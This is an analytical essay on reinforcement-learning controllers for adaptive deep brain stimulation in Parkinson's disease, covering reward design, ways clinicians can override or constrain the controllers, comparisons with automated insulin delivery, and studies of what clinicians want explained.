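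With the same measurements, B scores higher at the published weights and A scores higher at the others. A scores higher whenever the weight on beta power is more than 3.75 times the weight on current (0.30/0.08). The published ratio is 3.5, so changing the weight on current from −0.2 to −0.18 would reverse the order. A neurologist might reasonably prefer either setting, depending on whether the patient's main complaint was stiffness or speech.

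The weights can also mislead a reader about how much each term matters. Gupta and colleagues include time without current because they regard longer gaps between pulses as safer, and they give it half the weight of current strength. But each pulse lasts 0.3 milliseconds, so even at 180 Hz, current flows for only 5.4% of the time. Every setting therefore scores at least 0.946 on this term, and "off" scores 1. After weighting, the largest possible difference is 0.0054. Unless the scaling stretches these scores, the safety term can affect the choice only when settings score almost equally on the other terms.

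A reader can't check the scaling, because Gupta and colleagues state that they scale every component but don't give the constants, which act as a second set of weights. If an engineer divided beta power by a number half as large, both beta scores in the example would double, and A would win, −0.405 to −0.457, with the published weights. Beta power differs between patients, so a clinic would presumably need a new constant for each one.

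*ε-Neural Thompson Sampling of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease Treatment* shows how much a weight in the reward can matter. Its reward subtracts a penalty C for each step of 15 Hz. In tests with the standard algorithm that ε-NeuralTS modifies, the average frequency was about 120 Hz at C = 0.14 and 9 Hz at C = 0.50. Most of the fall came between C = 0.30 and C = 0.33, where the frequency dropped from 119 Hz to 62 Hz. The researchers chose 0.14 because it gave the lowest frequency that still kept the error index below 0.1. Nobody can measure that index in a patient, so a clinic would have to choose the weight another way.

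### Rewarding ever lower beta power

T3P's reward has no target for beta power. T3P is rewarded for lowering beta power from the Parkinson's level towards the healthy level, and also for an equal reduction below the healthy level. In the simulated brain, beta power under T3P ended 45% below the healthy model's 348,000, so more than a fifth of the total reduction was below the healthy level. Rewarding closeness to that level would reverse the published ranking, because the deep network TD3 ended 12,000 away from it, fixed stimulation 13,000 away and T3P about 158,000 away.

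The penalty on current does limit how far the controller suppresses beta power, because the penalty outweighs the extra reward when more current lowers beta power only slightly. But that limit depends on the size of the penalty, and it would match the healthy level of beta power only by coincidence. The lower threshold in the approved dual-threshold device sets a more direct limit.

Beta activity seems to have a normal function, though it is uncertain whether very low beta power harms patients. Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions*, review experiments in which people with Parkinson's disease judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. When told to favour accuracy over speed, the patients took longer to answer, and their beta power fell less steeply after the dots appeared. *Cortico-subcortical β burst dynamics underlying movement cancellation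 in humans* (2021) links brief bursts of beta to cancelling a movement.

Continuous DBS makes it harder for patients to slow down when a decision calls for caution, according to the studies that Herz and colleagues review. In two of three experiments with conflicting cues, it significantly increased errors among the fastest responses. These results don't isolate the effect of beta power, since stimulation changes much else in the brain. But impulse control disorders such as compulsive gambling become less common after the surgery. Herz and colleagues think this is because patients can then take less dopamine medication.

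Dyskinesia, or excess movement, is another possible harm. *Brain Stimulation in Neurology and Psychiatry*, a 2012 review, notes that it tends to occur when beta power is low, and suggests that suppressing beta might sometimes encourage it. It is unclear whether low beta causes dyskinesia, since medication can produce both.

The length of beta bursts may matter more than average beta power. *The modulatory effect of adaptive deep brain stimulation on beta bursts* (2017) reports that patients with a larger share of short bursts had milder impairment. Short bursts also occur in healthy monkeys, so they may be part of normal movement, although nobody had shown this in humans. A few long bursts and many short ones can produce the same average power, so T3P's reward would be the same for both.

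Setting a target for beta power would be an obvious fix, but the target is hard to choose. Su, Kumaravelu and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Evaluation of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controller*, built a simulated controller that steers beta power towards a target instead of minimising it. They argue that a fixed target may be wrong because beta changes during normal movement, so their controller can follow a changing target. Yet the constant target they tested was 110, also well below their model's healthy value of 162. Choosing a target is harder for patients, because surgeons don't implant leads in healthy people and nobody knows what a particular patient's beta power would be without the disease.

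### What a short formula reveals

A short formula makes some omissions obvious, which is a fair point in favor of bandits. A neurologist who reads T3P's three terms can notice within a minute that speech is missing and that beta power has no lower limit, and can ask the designers to change both before any patient receives the device. But reading the formula would not reveal a heartbeat in the signal, a missing scaling constant or a safety term that has little effect.

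The benefit also comes from publishing the reward, which designers can do for any kind of controller. The reward of ε-NeuralTS has only two terms, although a neural network makes the estimates. Gao and colleagues published an equally short reward for the deep networks they tested in patients. It penalized beta power only above a threshold, so lowering beta power further earned no extra reward, which made the deep network's goal more cautious on this point than the readable bandit's.

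The bandit does make it easier to see how the reward produces the ranking. Each value in T3P's table is an average of weighted sums, and the two terms for current follow directly from the setting. Anyone who has the scaling constants can therefore recover the average beta score from the table. For setting B in the example, it is

(0.1 × 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.191) / 0.7 = 0.38

A display could show this number beside each setting and re-rank the list as the clinician tried different weights, without any new stimulation. Designers would normally have to retrain a deep network to find out what it would do under a new reward.

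## Whether a clinician can override each kind of controller

The fourth premise is that a clinician can override a bandit's bad choice but cannot easily override a deep network's. A clinician is rarely there when a choice goes wrong, because the patient is at home and sees a neurologist only a few times a year. T3P picks a setting every second during a search, and TD3 picks one every tenth of a second. If visits are three months apart, TD3 would make about 79 million choices from one visit to the next. Nobody can approve these one by one, so the clinician has to arrange most overrides in advance, and the patient has to make the urgent ones.

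### Six ways to override

"Override" can mean at least six acts. This table shows who could perform each and what it would involve in the two designs.

| Act | Who, and when | T3P | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch adaptation off | The patient, within seconds | Bypass the controller | Bypass the controller |
| Limit the range | The clinician, at a visit | Delete the arms outside it | Cap or rescale the output |
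| Forbid one setting | The patient at home, if the design allows it, or the clinician at a visit | Delete one arm | Filter the output |
| Choose a setting by hand | The patient at home, within the clinician's limits, or the clinician at a visit | Bypass the controller | Bypass the controller |
| Change the objective | The clinician, at a visit, probably with an engineer's help | Recalculate the table | Usually retrain |
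| Restore an earlier state | The clinician, at a visit | Reload a saved table | Reload saved weights |

Switching adaptation off and choosing a setting by hand work the same way for any controller, because neither depends on how the controller makes its choices. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, two of the eight patients went back to continuous stimulation. One had few remaining symptoms and found the extra programming visits too burdensome. The other still had trouble walking, although this patient's home questionnaires showed better movement and well-being in adaptive mode. A controller that learned from those questionnaires would not have detected the walking problem that led this patient to stop.

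Clinicians in that study controlled the stimulation largely by setting limits on the current. One patient's tremor returned whenever the current was at its lower limit, especially before the next dose of medication, so the clinicians raised that limit from 2.2 to 2.4 milliamps. Among patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation, the final gap between the upper and lower limits averaged only 0.58 milliamps. It took 4 to 13 visits per patient to reach a satisfactory configuration or give up.

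An override can also miss the cause of a problem. In another patient, movement added noise to the beta signal, and the device responded with more current, which could make the involuntary movements worse. The clinicians lowered the upper limit, but they also switched to the signal from the other side of the brain and required it to stay high for longer before the device reacted.

A clinician can restore an earlier state of either controller by copying a file, whether it holds T3P's 31 averages and trial counts or a network's 125,001 parameters. A frozen network would then respond exactly as it did before, but T3P would start learning again at its next restart and might return to the choice that led the clinician to restore the old table.

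### The rejected setting at round 75

Gupta and colleagues tested one of these acts, forbidding a setting, in a simulated brain. After T3P had settled on its best arm, a simulated user reported discomfort at round 75. The program removed that arm, and T3P had settled on the next best by the end of round 111.

The change took 36 rounds, or 40 to 86 seconds at the round lengths they measured on their chips. That is oddly slow for a controller with a value table. Exploration had ended long before round 75, so if the program had only deleted the top row, it would have played the second row in the next round. A full new search of the 30 remaining arms would take 38 rounds (30 first trials plus eight rounds while ε falls to zero). The program therefore probably searched again almost from the beginning, though the paper doesn't explain this.

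If the controller started a new search, a patient who complains about one setting would have to sit through most or all of the others. The best arm in this simulator is 155 Hz at an amplitude of 1,000, and 24 of the 30 remaining arms have a higher amplitude, up to five times as high. Moving straight to the second row would spare the patient the search, but the value in that row may be based on one second of data from hours earlier. A sensible compromise might be to switch to the second row at once and delay the new search until the patient agrees to it.

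It is also unclear whether the ban would survive a restart. The published pseudocode takes the number of arms as an input but no list of forbidden arms, and it begins by playing every arm. If the device followed this pseudocode literally after a restart, it would try the rejected setting again and probably settle on it, since that setting had earned the best rewards. The patient might have to reject the same setting after every restart.

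A programmer could easily store the bans, but someone would have to decide when each ban should end. A setting that causes trouble at the peak of a dose may be the best one available three hours later. If a patient rejected two settings a month and no ban expired, only "off" would be left after 15 months.

The most serious gap is that the test doesn't address side effects at neighbouring settings. The simulated brain doesn't model discomfort, so the experimenters chose one arm to be unacceptable and in effect treated the other 30 as fine. In patients, a side effect is likely to extend over a group of settings. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, note that tolerance of stimulation typically depends on the charge delivered, which is proportional to amplitude times pulse width. T3P keeps the pulse width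 constant, so the charge per pulse depends only on the amplitude. If a patient can't tolerate 2,000 at 155 Hz because the pulses are too strong, the other 23 arms at 2,000 or above will probably be just as bad, and the ban removes none of them.

Deleting all 24 arms would be a better response, and the list format makes this easy. But someone has to recognise the pattern first, and a patient at home may know only that the last setting felt wrong.

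### Learning from neighbouring settings

Other methods can use the result at one setting to update the estimates for others. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates a smooth surface over all the settings, so a bad result at one also lowers the estimates for similar ones. Bayesian optimisation uses such a surface, along with the uncertainty at each point, to choose which setting to try next. *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation in a computational model* recommends Bayesian optimisation for DBS because it needs few trials and patients will probably tolerate little exploration.

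*Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) presents a version of Bayesian optimization for robots that keeps safety limits separate from the goal. A stimulator built this way could try to lower beta power while treating discomfort as a separate limit, so that a large drop in beta could never make up for slurred speech. It would need a measurement of discomfort, which the patient would probably have to supply.

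These methods can fail when the data are noisy. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge simulated searches of 1,200 trials over amplitude and pulse width. Standard Bayesian optimisation did not reliably find the best setting when the benefit was smaller than 0.3 standard deviations of the noise, and they cite a DBS study in which the effect on reaction time was only 0.185. The program ran too many trials at the edges of the allowed range, where its uncertainty was greatest. In a patient, the upper edge is also where side effects are most likely. A modified method that avoided the edges worked for benefits as small as 0.1 standard deviations. In all these simulations the program was given the true safety boundary, so they don't show that it could learn one from complaints.

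### Filtering a network's choices

An engineer can put a filter between a deep network and the electrode that can change what the patient receives without changing the network's weights. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 works that use such filters or restrictions, mostly for vehicles, robots and power systems.

The simplest filter is a cap. If the clinician sets a maximum of 2,000 and TD3 outputs 3,000, the device delivers 2,000. Lower outputs pass through unchanged. The controller that Gao and colleagues tested in patients outputs a fraction of the patient's usual amplitude, so lowering that amplitude rescales all of its outputs. If a clinician lowered it from 3.0 to 2.4 milliamps, an output of 0.7 would deliver 1.68 milliamps instead of 2.1, even though 2.1 was still allowed. A cap is easier to predict because it changes only outputs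 above the limit.

Masking suits networks that score every option on a list. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual method. The program replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number before turning the scores into probabilities. The chance of choosing that action becomes practically zero, and the other probabilities rise in proportion.

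In this invented example, a network chooses among five settings in one brain state, and the patient's speech slurs at the first setting. The critic's value is the estimated future reward.

| Setting | Critic's value | Chance of choice | After a ban on the first setting | After a cap at 2.5 mA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 Hz, 3.0 mA | −1.2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 Hz, 3.0 mA | −1.4 | 20% | 40% | 0 |
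| 130 Hz, 2.5 mA | −1.5 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 Hz, 2.5 mA | −1.9 | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 130 Hz, 2.0 mA | −2.0 | 5% | 10% | 17% |

If the clinician bans only the first setting, the most likely replacement is 100 Hz at 3.0 milliamps, which uses the same current and may also slur the patient's speech. Capping the current at 2.5 milliamps rules out both settings. This problem with neighbouring settings can occur with either the network or the bandit, and a cap works for both.

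The critic's column gives the second choice that Gupta and colleagues say is missing. After the ban, the best remaining value is −1.4, and after the cap it is −1.5. TD3's actor doesn't produce probabilities, but when its choice is forbidden, the device could deliver the allowed setting that the critics rank highest. The critics would have to stay on the device after training, which takes memory and some computing power. Krasowski and colleagues describe a related method from 2018 in which the network ranks the actions and a checking program, called a shield, carries out the highest-ranked one that passes.

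The device also needs a fixed fallback setting for when nothing on the list is acceptable or the signal has failed. In the example, this could be 130 Hz at 2.0 milliamps if the patient had used that setting comfortably before adaptation began.

Forbidding one exact setting is awkward for TD3 because its outputs are continuous. A ban on 155 Hz at 1,000 would still allow 155.1 Hz, so the clinician would have to forbid a region around the setting. A filter that moves each forbidden choice to the nearest allowed one would then deliver settings at the edge of that region, where the side effect may be almost as likely. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) introduces three ways to confine continuous choices to an allowed region from the outset. The allowed region has to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it never leaves it. A cap on amplitude meets this condition, but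 forbidding a region in the middle of the range breaks it, so in that case it is simpler to deliver the fallback setting whenever TD3 makes a forbidden choice.

Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, nearest-action and masking methods on a simulated pendulum and drone, using five algorithms, including TD3. The unrestricted networks broke the safety rules even after training had converged, while the restricted ones never did. Replacing unsafe actions, a comparatively simple method, gave the best performance on average.

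Their guarantee depends on a model of the machine that can identify which actions are safe. Nobody has such a model for a patient's speech or balance. A filter in a stimulator could guarantee only that the device never delivers a setting the clinician has forbidden. A bandit with a shortened list gives the same guarantee, and the list is more convenient than a filter. For stopping the controller, limiting it or forbidding a setting, the bandit's advantage is therefore smaller than premise 4 implies.

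### Teaching the network the correction

A filter doesn't change the network. TD3 might produce the forbidden setting ten times a second for months, and the filter would block it every time. That may be acceptable for a simple ban, but it is less satisfactory when the clinician wants the controller to learn something, such as using less current in the hours when the patient talks most.

Changing one row of a value table does not affect the others. A network uses the same weights in every state, so a correction for one state can alter its choices in others. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured this in networks learning Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes similar unexpected changes in states outside the batch of training examples.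 In a stimulator, an update made in response to slurred speech in the afternoon might change the current at night.

Careful retraining would probably disturb a stimulation policy less than these games suggest. When Gao and colleagues adjusted a network that already worked, they used learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ for a new one. They also tested each result under close supervision, but a patient seen monthly would wait up to a month for a correction. The training reward left out patients' satisfaction ratings, so a complaint could influence which policy the researchers tried next, but not what a policy learned.

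Adding a penalty to the reward may not be enough either. Huang and Ontañón trained networks to gather resources in a small strategy game where many commands were invalid. With a mask that blocked invalid commands, the networks reached an average score of 40 on all four map sizes. With only a penalty for invalid commands, none averaged more than 1 on the three larger maps. A stimulator would have far fewer forbidden settings than their game had invalid commands, so the difference might be much smaller in DBS. But the result is still a good reason to keep the filter even after retraining.

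The records used for retraining must also account for the filter. Suppose the network's output is 3.0 milliamps, the filter delivers 2.5, and the reward is good. If the record credits that reward to 3.0, the network learns to keep producing the forbidden current. Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of keeping these records and got the best results when they subtracted a penalty each time the filter changed the output. A bandit such as T3P can have the same problem. If a patient turns the current down by hand while T3P is testing an arm, the device credits the reward to that arm unless it discards the trial.

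### Behaviour under new limits

A ban can make a deep network's other estimates wrong as well, because a critic counts future rewards. For a network that picks the option with the highest value, training moves each value towards

r + γ × (value of the best choice in the next state)

where r is the immediate reward and γ discounts the future. If the best next choice has a value of −1.0 but a clinician forbids it, and the best one still allowed is worth −1.5, then with γ = 0.9 the old estimate is 0.45 too high. The error can differ from one setting to another, so the ranking of the allowed settings may change. Engineers can correct this by retraining with only the allowed choices in the formula, as Krasowski and colleagues explain. T3P's values cover a single round, so deleting one row leaves the rest as accurate as they were. Here the bandit's failure to look ahead makes it easier to correct.

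A capped network may also stop adapting. If most of its outputs are above the new maximum, the patient receives the maximum nearly all day, much as the approved device sometimes got stuck at a limit until clinicians changed its thresholds. An engineer could roughly estimate this by replaying old recordings through the capped network.

Lifting a limit can also cause problems. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest. On the largest map, the networks selected a non-existent unit about 150 times in games of at most 200 steps. The mask had blocked feedback on invalid commands, so the networks had never learned to avoid them. If a clinician lifted an old ban on a stimulation setting, the network's score for that setting could be just as uninformative. T3P's row for a banned arm would also be out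 of date. However, a display could show when the arm was last tried, and the clinician could ask the patient to try it again for a minute.

Under premise 4, the bandit's advantage is that a clinician can change its later choices without disrupting the rest of its policy, because it stores a separate value for each setting. A table that accounts for later steps would have only part of this advantage, because its values also depend on future choices.

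### How much control insulin pumps allow

Automated insulin delivery presents a similar problem and has far more users. A sensor measures glucose, and a program adjusts the dose from an insulin pump every few minutes while the patient is at home. Approved products range from highly adjustable to barely adjustable.

In Tandem's Control-IQ system, clinicians and users can change the background rate of insulin, the dose for a given amount of carbohydrate, and the correction factor, which is how much one unit of insulin should lower glucose (Messer and Breton, 2023, *Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology*). They can't change the correction target or the assumed duration of insulin action while automation is on. The iLet system needs only the patient's body weight to start and offers three glucose targets. Its users cannot override it with a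 manual dose, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* describes open-source systems built by people with diabetes as highly customisable but unregulated.

Some settings give less control than they appear to. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* describes a system in which the user and clinician program a background rate, but automated dosing soon adapts to the insulin the patient has actually received and no longer depends on that rate. This saves work, but a clinician who later changed the programmed rate to adjust the automated dose would have no effect on it. In Control-IQ, by contrast, the background rate strongly influences automated dosing, according to *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*. A learning stimulator could easily confuse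 clinicians in the same way if its screen still showed settings that the controller had stopped using.

Stimulators could have temporary modes like those in other products. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes the "Ease-off" function in CamAPS FX, which makes insulin dosing more cautious for up to 24 hours. Users can schedule it in advance. Someone whose speech suffers under strong stimulation might want a similar mode for an afternoon of meetings. Because it would end by itself, it would avoid the problem of permanent bans.

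The evidence that adjustable settings improve results is suggestive at best. Messer and Breton analysed data from 20,764 Control-IQ users. The quarter of users with the most aggressive correction factors, relative to their daily insulin, spent a median of 79.1% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 65.0% for the quarter with the least aggressive. Time spent with low glucose hardly differed. But people who already manage their diabetes well may choose more aggressive settings, and Messer works for the manufacturer. The strongest predictor of time in range was how often users gave themselves extra doses, so manual dosing still seemed to matter in a largely automated system.

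A system with few settings can also work. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* pools the trials of iLet and finds moderate improvements in long-term glucose levels and time in range. It also argues that less manual work makes the treatment accessible to more people, which seems plausible given that one of the eight patients with adaptive DBS gave up partly because of the programming visits. Neither analysis tested whether the settings themselves help, which would require giving two groups the same dosing program and letting only one group adjust it.

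Stimulators probably need more manual control than insulin pumps do. A glucose sensor measures the quantity the pump controls, so the iLet pump can block manual doses and still detect most of its dosing errors. A stimulator that follows beta power cannot detect slurred speech, so the patient needs a way to report it or turn the current down.

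## What clinicians who use stimulators say they need to know

Gupta and colleagues write that opaque networks reduce clinical trust. This assumes that clinicians want to see how a controller works. Schopp and colleagues asked clinicians about this. To their knowledge, theirs is the first study of what clinicians need explained about closed-loop brain devices.

### Twenty interviews in Germany and Switzerland

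The researchers looked for clinicians to interview in prominent publications, on institutional websites and in the German register of DBS centres, then followed up recommendations from experts. Everyone they interviewed had a medical degree, clinical experience and at least one publication in the field. Thirteen were neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists; 16 worked in Germany and four in Switzerland. The interviews took place between August 2024 and January 2025 and lasted 34 minutes on average. The researchers grouped the answers by theme and counted how many clinicians raised each one.

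| What the clinicians said | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Their strongest concerns were about the system's outputs | 11 |
| Technical details of the algorithm have little value for them | 9 |
| Charts and summaries of the training data would help (when prompted) | 9 |
| AI should support clinical judgment, not replace it | 8 |
| The system needs clearly defined safety boundaries | 7 |
| They would use an AI model even though it is opaque | 6 |
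| They doubt that training data cover the full range of symptoms | 4 |
| They want access to the raw data | 3 |
| They want formal explanation tools (unprompted) | 3 |

The technical details included the type of algorithm, the number of layers in a network and the number of parameters. One doctor admitted being uncomfortable with the difference between a random forest and a support vector machine, two standard machine-learning methods. Others compared AI with ordinary DBS, which helps patients although nobody fully understands how it works. This comparison is similar to London's argument about lithium, and Schopp and colleagues quote him in support.

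The clinicians said more about what a device might do to a patient. They wanted evidence of benefit from realistic trials, and several wanted hard limits on stimulation that the software could not exceed. Those concerned about these limits also had in mind situations such as driving, when a bad output could endanger other people.

Those who asked for explanation tools wanted to see the most influential inputs or try out what-if scenarios. One interviewee described a project with a start-up in which a hormone level was statistically significant for an algorithm's prediction. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense", because the hormone level only indicated that a patient was taking a drug reserved for the very sick. To spot this, the clinician needed to know which input the algorithm relied on, but not how the algorithm worked. A clinician would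 need the same information to spot that a stimulator had learned from heartbeats.

### A small and senior sample

Eighteen of the 20 clinicians were men. The researchers contacted 26 women, and two agreed. They report that 17% of the men they contacted agreed, which implies about 106 invitations to men and roughly 130 in total. Eleven of the interviewees were professors or heads of department and only one was a resident, so the sample includes almost no junior doctors, who might want more explanation.

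Even if the sample had been random, nine out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 23% to 68%. The counts also cover only what came up in conversation. Thirteen clinicians didn't mention safety boundaries, but presumably few of them would want a stimulator without any. In the group's later paper, *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, Schopp and colleagues overstate one of the results. They cite the interviews as showing that "most clinicians" are not interested in exhaustive algorithmic transparency, but nine out of 20 is slightly less than half.

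The interviewees also had little experience with learned controllers, because hardly any are in use. Nearly all the interviews took place before Medtronic's adaptive system received European approval in January 2025. The researchers do not report showing anyone a bandit's value table. A doctor who does not care how many layers a network has might still want to see a ranked list of stimulation settings.

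### When two explanations disagree

In a second set of interviews, from intensive care, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues questioned seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a program that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The researchers wanted to know what happens when two post-hoc methods explain the same alert differently. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, they describe one patient for whom the first method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first among three factors, while the second left it out. For another, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

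This did not bother the participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because the staff would then examine the patient and work out the cause. However, three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one doctor said that information out of context could make a clinician less certain.

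This tolerance may not carry over to stimulators. The alerts in the scenarios were all correct, but on a ward some alerts are false, and clinicians don't know in advance which ones. An alert also only sends someone to the bedside, while a controller that sets the current chooses the dose of treatment, usually with no clinician present. One senior doctor in the study trusted the program to list the patients to see first but not "to tell me what dose of drug to use".

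### Explanations in published research

Researchers rarely explain the models they build for these devices. *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2026) analysed 161 studies of closed-loop neurotechnology that used AI or other complex algorithms, drawn from a search of five databases in January 2025. Fourteen (9%) applied an explanation method, usually one that ranks or selects influential inputs. Several of the 14 models predicted something other than stimulation, such as surgical complications or the severity of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Four of the 161 studies used reinforcement learning, only one of them for DBS, and none of the four applied an explanation method.

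The 9% includes only studies whose researchers applied an explanation method, so it does not measure the share of devices that clinicians can understand. Thirty of the included studies used linear discriminant analysis, which produces a weighted sum that a person can check by hand, but that alone did not count towards the 9%. The review also excluded simple and threshold-based algorithms, including the kind used in Medtronic's approved device. It would probably have excluded T3P too, both because T3P is simple and because its tests used no human data.

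Schopp and colleagues attribute the low figure to weak batteries and processors, a trade-off between accuracy and readability, and the different priorities of developers and clinicians. Small samples may also contribute. Fifty-three of the studies reported on fewer than five participants, and a ranking of inputs learned from so few people could easily change with the next patient.

### A dashboard for clinical questions

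In their proposal for "clinically meaningful explainability", Schopp and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that existing methods were designed to expose an algorithm's structure rather than to support patient care. They would judge an explanation by whether a clinician or patient can interpret it, act on it and use it in clinical reasoning. For example, a program that recommends initial DBS parameters should also show which of the patient's data it used, how similar settings have previously affected symptoms and side effects, and what the medical literature reports.

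Schopp and colleagues' reference design, NeuroXplain, adds a clinician dashboard to the Summit RC+S, Medtronic's research stimulator. The dashboard would display the timestamped local field potential (LFP), the patient's activity, the current stimulation settings and, where available, symptom data from wearable sensors. Clinicians would see the supporting evidence, expected benefit and possible side effects beside each recommendation, and could label the recommendation "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant". The published example uses dummy data. Schopp and colleagues call for studies of whether such explanations improve understanding, decisions and patients' outcomes, but have not reported one for this dashboard.

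The dashboard design seems sensible, but much of its most useful content would have to come from outside the controller. T3P's reward leaves out speech and walking, so a dashboard could not use T3P's table, or a deep network trained on the same reward, to predict how stimulation would affect either. Someone would have to record symptoms at different settings, which is slow whichever algorithm the device runs.

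The dashboard is also designed for a clinician to approve recommendations at routine visits. That would work for a program that proposes new limits every three months, but T3P searches second by second, so a clinician could approve only the range of settings.

### Limits and predictable behaviour

These interviews weaken the case for bandits in one respect. A readable value table shows how the algorithm ranks its options, but few of the clinicians asked how the algorithm works. More of them asked what the device might do to a patient and what would stop it from doing harm.

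A panel of DBS experts gave similar weight to limits. Guidetti, Bocci and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, asked 21 specialists to rate 42 statements in up to three rounds, with a summary of the group's answers after each round. Consensus required at least 80% of the panel to choose the same answer. No statement reached consensus in the first round. In the second, the only technical statement to reach it was that automatic programming would be safe as long as stimulation stays between an upper and a lower limit; 90% agreed. Eight of the 21 had drafted the statements and the other 13 could only rate them, so this is weaker evidence of what clinicians would ask for themselves, but it is a separate study that also supports the importance of limits.

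An engineer can put limits on either a bandit or a deep network, so the request for limits gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Predictable behaviour is harder to achieve, and T3P isn't especially predictable. It holds one setting between searches, but its published rule doesn't prevent a new search of all 31 settings from starting while the patient is driving. Unless a designer changed that, a frozen network with a tight cap might be closer to what these clinicians described.

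The interviews also provide some support for bandits. Schopp and colleagues report that clinicians valued ranked outputs and confidence estimates that fit their medical judgment. T3P's table ranks its outputs in units close to those neurologists already use, although it lacks confidence estimates. T3P also learns only from the patient it treats, which mostly removes the worry about unrepresentative training data. Gao and colleagues trained their networks separately for each patient, so those networks largely share this advantage.

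### Engineers, regulators and patients

A defender of readable controllers can reply that people other than clinicians need to understand them, since a clinician who ignores the algorithm is relying on someone else having examined it. One interviewed clinician repeatedly said that checking how a machine had reached its result was "overrated" for doctors, but that engineers need to understand the machine well enough to repair it and to decide when to take it out of service.

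This is probably the best use for T3P's short rule. The missing restart test in its pseudocode would matter little to most neurologists reading a screen, but an engineer or regulator could find it in an afternoon and ask for a correction before any patient received the device. Regulators may also have to ask for such information. Schopp and colleagues expect AI-based stimulators to count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. The Act sets transparency requirements for high-risk systems, though they say it is still unclear what those requirements will mean in practice.

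Patients' needs are harder to judge from these studies because none interviewed patients. One clinician guessed that AI and its training data are irrelevant to 99.9% of patients. Schopp and colleagues, drawing on earlier literature, hold that patients need explanation more than clinicians do, because opacity can undermine patients' autonomy and informed consent. Both could be right if patients care little about the algorithm but a lot about what it is allowed to do to them without their approval. Schopp and colleagues propose that the patient's own controls show the state of the therapy in plain language and always let the patient switch the device off.

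Patients may not be taught even the basics of adjusting their stimulation at the first programming session. *Real-world deep brain stimulation programming practices for Parkinson's disease in India* (Pal, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 clinicians who program DBS. In that session, 46 covered how to check the battery, but only 23 covered how to adjust the parameters.

### How needs may change with use

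Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new. Eleven of their 14 participants said that trust grows through repeated use and accurate predictions, and some expected junior staff to need more explanation than senior staff. The researchers interviewed each person once, and most had never used an AI tool at work, so they were predicting how trust would develop. Building trust through use also depends on feedback. An intensive-care nurse finds out within hours whether an alert was right, while a neurologist may wait months to hear how a stimulator has behaved.

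For stimulators, the demand for explanations could grow. Schopp and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may care little about explanations now because so few working systems exist. That is likely to change, since 42 of the 50 clinicians in the Indian survey already used a feature that records brain signals through the stimulator, and 45 intended to make adaptive DBS part of their routine practice. Pal and colleagues did not ask what these clinicians would want to know about adaptive DBS.

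In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, clinicians needed to see the threshold values to correct a current that had stuck at one of its limits. A neurologist who shows no interest in the algorithm during a half-hour interview may well want those values the first time a patient calls about a device that has stopped adapting.

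## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

The fifth premise is that clinicians who have a readable controller will judge and correct it well. Interviews can't settle this, since people may ask for an explanation and then not use it. Nobody seems to have tested this with clinicians using a learned stimulation controller, so the evidence comes from other fields, mainly from experiments in which doctors were free to reject a program's advice.

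### A value table for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but often disagree about the doses. A reinforcement-learning system called the AI Clinician learned from hospital records which doses were associated with better survival. It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses in each, so its table can hold 18,750 values. Nobody could read them all, but a doctor treating one patient needs only the 25 for that patient's current state.

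*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) tested a rebuilt version of this system with 24 intensive-care clinicians in the eastern United States. Using real patient records, each clinician decided whether to raise, lower or maintain the dose of each drug for four patients. They had no advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that most influenced how the system classified the patient. For the fourth, the chart instead ranked five treatments by estimated value, which is about as close as these experiments come to showing clinicians a bandit's value table.

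The ranked chart of measurements made no visible difference to clinicians' decisions. They chose the system's treatment about 42% of the time whichever form the advice took, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen any advice. They rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart. The ranked treatments raised the rating by 0.75 points, which was not statistically significant. The 42% represents only ten of the 24 decisions in each condition, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 61%. Everyone also saw the conditions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system might explain some of the change in the ratings.

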